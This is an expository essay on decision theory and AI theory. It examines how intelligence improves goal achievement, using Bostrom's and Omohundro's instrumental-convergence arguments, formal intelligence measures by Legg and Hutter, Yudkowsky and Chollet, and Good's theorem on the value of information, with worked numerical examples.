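# How intelligence helps agents reach their goals through better decisions and lower costs

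## The claim and the terms it needs

Decision theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often use "intelligence" to mean the capacity to turn information and computation into choices that reach goals. An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Most people would expect a more intelligent agent to get more of what it wants. It might do so by choosing a better course of action, or by reaching the same result with less time, money and energy. The idea has roots in the economics of rational choice. A few writers made it more specific between 2007 and 2012, when they asked what very capable machines would do, whatever goals their builders gave them.

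The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the claim in two parts in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is that an agent that becomes more rational and intelligent will usually make better decisions, which gives it a better chance of reaching its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. The second concerns better technology, which at its simplest means "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". Examples are algorithms that run faster on a program's existing hardware and, for an agent that builds things, engineering that uses cheaper materials and less energy.

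Success here means achieving the agent's own goals, whatever they are. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Bostrom would call this man intelligent if he plans very well, even though he may be irrational in some deeper sense.

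Four years before Bostrom's paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive towards efficiency. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, later explained the reasoning with the example of a chess-playing robot. Most goals need physical and computational resources. The robot uses resources once to discover and install a better search algorithm, then benefits for as long as it runs, so it gains more the sooner it makes the change.

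The argument depends on how long the robot will run. If it spends 100 hours on the rewrite and saves one hour a day afterwards, it recovers that time after 100 days. A robot due to be scrapped in two months should keep its current algorithm, because the rewrite would save it only about 60 hours.

### Expected utility and resources

Both writers rely on the standard model of rational choice. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how far they satisfy the agent's final goals. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

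EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) describes a procedure in which the agent lists its possible actions, works out the likely consequences of each, computes each action's expected utility and takes the action with the highest. The agent then observes what happens and revises its probabilities using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Omohundro admits that this procedure is simple in the abstract but hard to carry out, and he describes much of AI as the attempt to do so efficiently.

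According to a theorem in economics, an agent that does not act as if it maximised some expected utility can lose resources with no compensating benefit, by its own values. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the simplest case. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, wasting time and energy, and never ends up anywhere he likes better. Other agents can make money from him, and Omohundro concludes that competition pushes agents towards rationality.

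Bostrom is less convinced that an agent needs fully coherent beliefs. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of fixing them. He and Omohundro disagree less than it seems, because Omohundro says only that a self-improving system will want to remove all its irrationalities if doing so is "not too expensive". Whether a given inconsistency is worth fixing then depends on whether the benefit justifies the effort.

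A resource is anything that could serve several purposes but that the agent can spend only once, so that using it for one purpose means going without another: an hour, a dollar, a joule, a second of processor time. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, a work of philosophy, argues that even an agent with a single end, such as making money, and more than enough resources to achieve it has a duty to be thrifty, because one end may require many subsidiary ones. That seems right as long as the agent has some doubt about whether its resources will last, since wasting resources that could never run out would not keep it from its end.

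Efficiency also depends on how an agent divides its resources. In the Stanford talk, Omohundro's "resource balance principle" says that the last unit of a resource should add equally to expected utility wherever the agent uses it. His example is two programs that share a fixed amount of memory, each running faster the more it gets. To use invented numbers, suppose the first takes 100/*s* seconds when it has *s* megabytes, the second takes 400/*s*, and there are 30 megabytes in all. An even split gives a total of about 33.3 seconds. Giving 10 megabytes to the first and 20 to the second reduces the total to 30 seconds. At that point one more megabyte would save either program about one second, so no transfer helps. The saving comes entirely from a better decision about how to divide the same memory.

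### Three terms

An agent's net success in some undertaking can be split up as follows:

net success = plan value − execution cost − thinking cost

Plan value is the expected utility of the chosen plan's results, before subtracting costs. Execution cost is what the agent spends carrying out the plan. Thinking cost is what it spends finding the plan, including the upkeep of whatever does the thinking.

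A baker has a wedding cake to deliver. She earns £400 if it arrives on time and nothing if it is late. Her usual road gives her a 90% chance of arriving on time and costs £10 in fuel, so she expects to net £350. If she spends half an hour checking maps and traffic reports, she finds a route with a 97% chance and £8 of fuel, which raises her expected net to £380 before counting her time. If that half hour is worth £15 to her, she expects to net £365, and the search was worthwhile. If she could have earned £60 in the same half hour, the figure falls to £320, and she should have taken the usual road. She has to decide whether to search before she knows what she will find.

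Separating the three terms shows which one each mechanism affects, but the separation is only a convenience. Strictly, the utility of the outcome already includes every cost, and the terms interact, since a plan finished late may be worth less.

| Mechanism | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Better information and prediction | Raises plan value, because truer probabilities point to better options |
| Searching more options | Raises plan value, unless errors of judgement pick out the wrong option |
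| Limited capacity | Holds plan value below the best available and makes precision costly |
| Knowing when to stop thinking | Trades thinking cost against plan value |
| More efficient methods | Cut execution cost, and thinking cost too if the method is a faster algorithm |
| Limits set by the world | Put a ceiling on plan value and a floor under execution cost |
| Other agents who react | Move plan value up or down |

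### What intelligence is not

Knowledge, speed, wealth and authority also help agents reach their goals, and it is easy to credit their effects to intelligence. A taxi driver with twenty years' experience in a city will reach the station before a brilliant visitor, but will lose that advantage in an unfamiliar city. If two people misread a contract in the same way, the faster reader will sign it sooner but will not have understood it any better. A wealthy traveller who gets the timetable wrong can hire a car and still catch the flight. A manager with the authority to move a meeting can do so with one message, while a more intelligent junior colleague has to persuade six people.

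Intelligence is not fully separate from an agent's other advantages. Much knowledge comes from earlier thinking, a faster thinker can fit more steps into an hour, and a wealthy agent can hire advisers. So the relevant quantity is the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much more of its goals an agent achieves with slightly more intelligence and the same knowledge, speed, wealth and authority.

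If intelligence just meant success at reaching goals, the claim that it helps agents reach their goals would be true by definition. Bostrom describes intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which avoids this problem because an agent can have the skill and still fail. Measuring the skill separately from success is harder than defining it separately.

### Where Bostrom's claim stops

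Bostrom himself lists cases in which an agent may have no use for more intelligence or knowledge, or may prefer less.

- An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own expertise.
- Thinking and learning take time, effort, storage and processing. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good and digests part of its own brain.
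- Information that will never change any of the agent's decisions is worth nothing to it, unless it values knowledge for its own sake.
- Strategic commitments, and the impression an agent makes on others, can reward it for knowing less.
- Some final goals include ignorance, as when a reader does not want to know how the novel ends.

Bostrom adds that all of these often apply to humans. At the other extreme, cognitive enhancement is enormously valuable to an agent that has nearly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future to its liking. For most agents, which fall between these extremes, he claims only that cognitive enhancement tends to help them reach their goals.

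He qualifies the claim about technology in a similar way. The agent has to obtain the new technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has, all of which takes resources. Whether the technology helps also depends on whose goals are in question. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, which benefited mill owners, but the handloom weavers who fought them may have had good reasons, since the looms were about to make their skills worthless.

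### Helping and being worth the price

Whether more intelligence would help an agent is a separate question from whether the agent has reason to pay for it, though people often confuse the two. More intelligence helps if, supposing it were free, it would raise plan value or lower costs. Whether it is worth paying for depends on how that gain compares with the price and with what the same money and time would achieve elsewhere. A statistics course would probably help almost any shopkeeper, but one with a leaking roof should use the money and time to repair it instead.

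In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes the same distinction about wealth. He would happily possess many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing wealth is difficult and carries risks of failure that possessing it does not.

An agent can have a reason to do something without doing it. Bostrom moves from the reason to the action in a single sentence, where he says that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes more cautious later versions, including one from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who says only that the means are useful. Saying that agents will pursue something also doesn't specify how far they will go to get it. As the same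 paper points out, most people sometimes pursue money, but few rob banks for it.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin's main objection is that before anyone can call a means useful for most goals, they need an account of what it is to *promote* a goal. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it, but that requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet a job applicant whose appointment is already fixed, and who would spoil it by sending any message, promotes his goal by doing nothing. Other baselines have counterexamples too.

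Sharadin's remedy is to make promotion a comparison between two actions. Doing A rather than B promotes goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

On this account, "more resources promote almost any goal" is incomplete because it doesn't say which amounts are being compared. Extreme wealth promotes nearly every goal compared with having no wealth, but not compared with having moderate wealth. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. He is discussing the acquisition of resources rather than intelligence, but the example applies to both, since buying gum requires enough intelligence to find the shop and being a genius doesn't help further.

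Bostrom gives a partial answer in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check its count, and then to check the checks, for ever smaller gains in certainty. But he says this holds only if no alternative action has a higher expected utility. If thinking uses up something the agent values, further checking soon loses more expected utility than it gains.

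The objection undermines the broad claim that more intelligence is better for almost any goal at any level. It does not affect comparisons between particular options for a particular goal, such as the baker's two routes, because expected utility compares options anyway. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the original arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and offered mathematical models in their place.

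A more recent formal treatment, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), supports the basic idea but also limits it. It models an agent's situation as a finite decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chances, and allows any utility function over the final outcomes. The paper defines three strengths of instrumental convergence and finds something "importantly right" in the idea that power is useful for most goals. It also proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. If intelligence is such a goal, the same result applies to it, and in many choices, knowing that intelligence is generally useful does not tell us which option the agent should take.

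## Measuring intelligence by results and by resources used

Bostrom treats intelligence as a skill that an agent can have and still fail to reach its goals, so counting successes is not enough to measure it. Most formal measures still start from results, but they differ in how they combine results from different situations and in whether an agent scores lower if it uses more time or computing power to get the same result.

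### Performance across every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this definition into a formula. Each time the agent acts in their framework, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Each environment has its own rule for what earns a reward, so the framework covers winning a game, solving a puzzle or finding food.

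In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%. A player who keeps count and switches to guessing two will therefore earn twice as much per round, on average, as one who always guesses one.

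An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight and added up over all environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
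- V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments, one that takes 5 bits to describe and one that takes 20. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.000001. A generalist that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.016, roughly 16,000 times as much. For the same reason, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess, scores very low.

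The limit on total reward makes it unnecessary to choose a separate time horizon for comparing agents. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but the second overtakes it after turn 640. Which one is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter did not want to decide this themselves, so they made that weighting part of the rewards in each environment.

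V is an expected reward, so an intelligent agent can do worse than a foolish one on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A player who was not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and survive.

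AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its history and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can approach the true score.

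The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a polynomial that gives 58 also fits the four numbers. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems fair. With infinitely many environments the weights can't all be equal, but many unequal weightings would work, so the need for some weighting doesn't show that this one is right. Complexity also depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter concede that changing this machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent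 agents if the machine is simple.

The formula does not penalize an agent for the computation it uses. The environment stays still until the agent acts, so an agent that computes for a century between actions can score the same as one that answers at once. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately. They call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong": superfluous if every real agent faces such limits anyway, and wrong because people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter still consider efficiency important in AI research, and their measure rewards agents for learning quickly from data.

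### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a measure that applies to a single result. He calls it optimisation power, and calculating it takes four steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes, which gives the chance that a random pick would do as well.
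4. Take the reciprocal of this fraction, and then its base-two logarithm, to get a number of bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the example of an agent that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the agent has exerted log₂(4) = 2 bits of optimisation power. Twenty bits is enough to hit a target that makes up about one millionth of the possibilities. A Toyota Corolla scores extremely high because almost no arrangement of its atoms would make a working car, even though Yudkowsky points out that some arrangements would be faster, safer and more fuel-efficient.

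The measure needs only a ranking of outcomes, which helps when comparing agents that want different things. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky rejects average utility as an alternative because adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged, so there is no common scale on which to compare two agents. He also rejects IQ tests as too tied to humans, comparing their use to the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane to do well on a "Fly-Q test" standardised on the average pigeon.

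### The same result at different costs

Suppose a lock has a four-digit code. There are 10,000 possible codes, so finding the right one takes about 13.3 bits of information. Someone who tries codes at random, without repeating any, will need about 5,000 attempts on average. A second person notices that four of the keys are worn. If the code uses each of those digits once, only 24 codes are left, and she will need about 12.5 attempts on average. Both people open the lock, but she needs about one four-hundredth as many attempts.

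The blind searcher and the observant one have equal optimisation power. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that if you ignore the number of evaluations, the time taken and the resources used, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had already proposed in the post to divide optimisation power by the resources used, and he summed up intelligence as "efficient optimization". By this measure, the blind searcher scores about 0.003 bits per attempt and the observant one about 1.06.

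Yudkowsky was responding to a senior AI researcher who had suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this counted resources as if they were results. He divides results by the resources used to achieve them. This is also why he calls evolution stupid by human standards even though humans can't yet build a butterfly, since human engineers use vastly less time and material.

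The ratio depends on which resources we count. If each attempt takes three seconds, the blind search takes a little over four hours on average and the observant one about 38 seconds. If the observant searcher also spends a minute studying the keys, she is about 150 times faster rather than 400.

Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, while Yudkowsky includes it, but they disagree mainly about what the word should mean. Both results and efficiency matter for an agent's net success.

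The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, includes the division in a formula based on Legg and Hutter's. He calls the result "efficient pragmatic general intelligence":

Πeff(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) × *γ*(*g*, *μ*) × *τ*(*g*, *μ*, *T*) × (*η*(*Q*) / *Q*) × V(*π*, *μ*, *g*, *T*)

The sum runs over environments *μ*, goals *g*, time intervals *T* and amounts of resources *Q*. The weight *ν* sets how much each environment counts, and *γ* sets how much each goal counts within it. Whoever uses the formula can choose these weights, which replace Legg and Hutter's fixed weighting by simplicity. The term *τ* is 1 if it makes sense to judge that goal over an interval of that length, and 0 if it doesn't. The term *η*(*Q*) is the probability that the agent uses *Q* units of resources, and V is how much of the goal it can expect to achieve.

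This formula divides before averaging, so lucky early successes raise the score a lot. If each attempt at the lock uses one unit, the observant searcher scores about 160 times as high as the blind one, although she needs only 1/400 as many attempts on average.

A more serious problem is that a ratio can favour agents that achieve very little using few resources. An agent that achieves a tenth of its goal using 1 unit scores 0.1, while an agent that achieves the whole goal using 20 units scores 0.05. Suppose the whole goal is worth £1,000, a tenth of it is worth £100, and each unit costs £1. The first agent nets £99 and the second nets £980. Subtracting the cost, as in the baker's case, puts them in the right order, but it requires a price for every resource.

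Goertzel also suggests treating goal achievement, time, memory and energy as separate objectives instead of using a ratio. One agent then ranks above another only if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* reports that Hanson instead wanted a production function, a formula for how much a system produces on a given task, given its inputs and features. We could then ask how much the output rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay the same.

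One problem with the ratio of results to resources is that it can give the same method very different scores. In blind search, the best of 1,000 random draws typically reaches about 10 bits, and the best of a million about 20, so the score falls from 0.01 bits per draw to 0.00002. A production function would put both results on one curve, where each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit. A more intelligent searcher would be on a higher curve.

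Yudkowsky acknowledged that dividing optimisation by resources is "a very naive method". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. A blind searcher would need about a trillion times as much work to get the extra 40 bits, rather than twice as much.

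He was not convinced that a production function would do better. A partial derivative, he noted, also divides output by resources, only at the margin. He had further doubts about measuring the inputs and outputs:

- Information is hard to add up. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and it isn't clear how much of a resource someone has used when they write an essay by drawing on a thousand memories.
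- Market prices put a value on inputs and outputs, but someone has to work out those prices. "A society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations", he wrote.
- Omohundro's rule for balancing resources gives a mind internal prices, but an observer can't easily interpret them. If a mind trades two units of processor time for one of memory, memory may really be worth twice as much, or the mind may just be bad at using its processor.
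- Data on what employers pay for IQ cover only the differences between humans. Yudkowsky asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund.

Hanson's proposal seems to better describe how intelligence and resources combine, but Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't measure an unfamiliar mind from the outside. To use it, we must already know which inputs and outputs matter.

Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked. The observant searcher ranks above the blind one. But suppose a third person has a machine that tries 100 codes a second and opens the lock in 50 seconds on average. The observant searcher takes about 98 seconds, including her minute of study, but needs no machine. We can't rank these two without knowing what the machine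 costs and what the time is worth.

A partial ordering is enough to support the claim that intelligence helps, because that claim compares agents with the same resources. Measuring the marginal return to intelligence requires more than a partial ordering.

### Two problems of ten million bits

A commenter named Toby objected that optimisation power can give an easy problem a higher score than a hard one. He described two problems that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. A few lines of code can solve it, but only two outputs work, all ones and all zeros, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. This is much harder, but far more outputs work, so a solution scores lower.

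Yudkowsky replied that this problem looks easy only because people immediately see the short program. If an agent could only try outputs at random and learn whether each one passed, the problem with identical bits would be harder, because fewer outputs pass. Another commenter answered that if the tester said how close each attempt came, the problem with identical bits would still be much easier.

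Toby's objection shows that optimisation power is a poor measure of how hard a problem is, but it is weaker against using optimisation power to measure how rare a result is, which is all the calculation is meant to measure. But dividing by resources makes matters worse, because the few lines of code get almost ten million bits for hardly any computation.

Yudkowsky's answer was to consider how easily an agent could find the program, and to judge the agent on many kinds of problem. His fuller definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Toby then asked which domains he meant. Yudkowsky can't count them all equally, because the "no free lunch" theorems prove that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. So he also needs a way to weight problems. Legg and Hutter have one, but it relies on the preference for simplicity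 that critics dispute.

*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) defines the difficulty of a goal as its complexity relative to the ability of the system pursuing it, or relative to a benchmark. This definition fits Toby's example, since the problem with identical bits is hard for a random guesser and easy for a programmer. But it makes difficulty depend on ability, so we would need to measure ability first.

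### Choosing a baseline

Optimisation power compares a result with what would have happened by chance, so it depends on how we define chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the definition explicit with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Optimisation power, in bits, is then the negative base-2 logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

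Opening the lock takes 13.3 bits if the default is guessing among all 10,000 codes, but only about 4.6 bits if the default is someone who already knows about the worn keys. Noticing the worn keys accounts for the 8.7-bit difference.

One commenter on the 2023 post imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One produces the best possible world by the agent's preferences and the other produces a taco, so pressing the first scores vastly more bits. One possible fix is a default that reflects how easy each outcome is to bring about, so that a taco counts for less in Berkeley than in a desert. The commenter replied that working out the right default is "the entire problem". Another commenter defended the measure as describing how surprised we would be by the result if we assumed that nothing was optimising for it.

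That defence makes the score depend partly on what the observer knows. This matters less when we compare two definite results by the same preferences, because changing the default can change the gap between their scores but cannot give the worse result a higher score.

With gambles, however, an action can have more optimisation power but lower expected utility. Suppose there are three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action gives the middle outcome for certain. Its expected utility is 3, and its optimisation power is about 0.58 bits. Another action gives an even chance of the best or the worst outcome. Its expected utility is 2, but its average optimisation power is about 0.79 bits. The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another, so it gives the gamble a higher score even though the agent should turn it down.

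*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to make the measure depend on utilities again. One attempt measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. In the example above, the best outcome scores about 0.81 bits. Adding an imaginary fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score to about 1.58 bits, although an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the measure.

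A proof from August 2023 explains why it is hard to do better. It starts from six reasonable requirements for a measure of how much an action optimises:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should not make the score jump.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number should not affect it.
- Adding a constant to all of them should not affect it either.
- The score should be zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
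- Actions with higher expected utility should score higher.
- The score of a gamble between two actions should be the average of their scores.

The only measures that meet all six requirements are expected utility with zero set at the default level and some choice of scale. The requirements are therefore consistent, but a measure that satisfies them adds little to the expected utility we started with. One alternative is to drop the requirement about averages and score an improvement by the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce the same improvement.

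### Wealth and experience

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts, Hanson pointed out that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. A rich man who can't open the lock can pay a locksmith £80 to open it. Another commenter replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. This is often true, but the intelligence then belongs to the locksmith or the engineers, and the buyer needs only enough to find them.

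Counting the £80 as a resource would reduce the rich man's score, which is one reason to divide results by resources. But to compare him with the observant searcher, we would have to decide how many seconds of her time £80 is worth, which is again the problem of prices. People also use many resources they don't pay for. A commenter on *Optimization* said that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet he might be able to build a motor vehicle, while on a desert island he might manage a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and said this was one reason he speaks of "optimization processes" rather than just optimisers. Hochberg goes further and makes technology, society and groups an essential part of a theory of intelligence.

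Experience is another advantage that can be mistaken for intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue that solving a difficult problem immediately reflects experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of solutions. They want to measure how quickly an agent learns and adapts.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met before. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 2,000, the first is more intelligent on this measure, at least for tasks of that kind. A program that matched them because its designers had written expert knowledge into it would get little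 credit for doing so.

Chollet's measure separates intelligence from skill better than the others do, but it still divides by a resource. Its resources are experience and prior knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky's are time and computation, so a system that learns from very few examples can score well even if it uses enormous computing power on each one.

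## How better information and prediction improve a choice

One agent often reaches its goals more fully than another because it knows more about what its actions will lead to. The baker who checked the traffic reports found a better route because the reports changed her estimate of which road would get the cake there on time. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, which is the expected utility of choosing after learning something minus the expected utility of choosing without learning it.

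A more intelligent agent can draw more information from the same data. For the agent's decision, this is equivalent to having a more accurate test.

Suppose a company can invest in a project that has a 40% chance of success. Success earns 100 and failure loses 50, so investing without a test earns 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 on average. Declining earns 0. If a perfect test showed in advance whether the project would succeed, the company would invest only in the successful cases and earn 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, which is 30 more than without the test.

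Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. The probability of a positive result followed by success is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and that of a positive result followed by failure is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the company invests only after a positive result, its expected gain is 32 − 6 = 26, so the test adds 16. The table gives the same calculation for two weaker tests.

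| Accuracy of the test | Chance of success after a positive result | Chance of success after a negative result | Expected gain with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 73% | 14% | 26 | 16 |
| 60% | 50% | 31% | 12 | 2 |
| 55% | 45% | 35% | 10 | 0 |

The company breaks even when the chance of success is one third. After a negative result from the 55% test, the chance is still 35%, so the company invests anyway. The test is worth nothing because it never changes the company's decision, even though it changes its beliefs.

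### Good's theorem

None of these tests has a negative value. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that free evidence an agent can act on never lowers the expected utility of its choice. He was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor could base the probability that Eclipse will win only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding, or on everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second probability if each is correct relative to its evidence.

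Good was not the first to find the proof. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, to Leonard Savage's book of 1954, and to a 1931 article by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson. It takes four steps:

1. Write EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of action *a* once the agent has learned evidence *e*. Before the agent learns anything, the expected utility of *a* is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*).
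2. An agent that chooses now takes the single action with the highest average. Call it *a*\*.
3. An agent that waits takes whichever action has the highest EU(*a* | *e*) for the evidence it receives. That action is at least as good as *a*\*, because *a*\* is still available.
4. Since waiting does at least as well for every *e*, it does at least as well on average: Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*).

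Choosing the best option after seeing the evidence gives an average value at least as high as choosing *a*\*, the option with the best average, beforehand. The two values are equal only if *a*\* would remain among the best options whatever the evidence turned out to be. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or give each state the regime that suits it best. The second policy can't do worse, because any state can still have the regime the government would have imposed on all of them.

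Good replied to Ayer that consulting what we already know is itself a kind of observation. The same proof therefore shows that it is worth doing when it takes almost no time or effort.

The guarantee holds only on average, and true evidence can still mislead. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she would stay in. If she learns that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10 and she goes, but if it is windy she ends up with 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it is raining leaves her 2 worse off on windy days, 6 better off on sunny days and no different on rainy ones, an average gain of about 1.3.

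The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing in money, time or effort, including the effort of working out what it implies.
- Gathering it doesn't change the world or spoil the options. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and assures Abbott that it is, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
- The state of the world doesn't depend on how the agent would choose without the evidence. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines a psychologist who puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she correctly predicts you would pick unaided. A note that names the right box with 90% reliability would reduce your expected winnings from $1 to 90 cents.
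- The agent knows that it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms's compulsive loser updates correctly but then picks the worst.
- The evidence is true, and the possible findings don't overlap, so exactly one of them can be true.
- The agent maximises expected utility, calculated from its own probabilities.
- Nobody else reacts to what the agent has learned, as a rival in a game might.

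### Why the first improvement can be worthless

In the project example, a test is worth nothing to the company until its accuracy *q* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%, which is about seven percentage points better than a coin toss. Above that, the test is worth 70*q* − 40, so each additional percentage point of accuracy adds 0.7.

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that under certain conditions the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* points out that free information never has a negative value, so unless it is useless in any amount, there must be some range over which each extra unit is worth more than the last. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, illustrates the result with an agent that has a finite number of worthwhile options. The company is such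 an agent. It prefers to invest at any probability above one third, and a weak test can't lower its estimate from 40% to below that.

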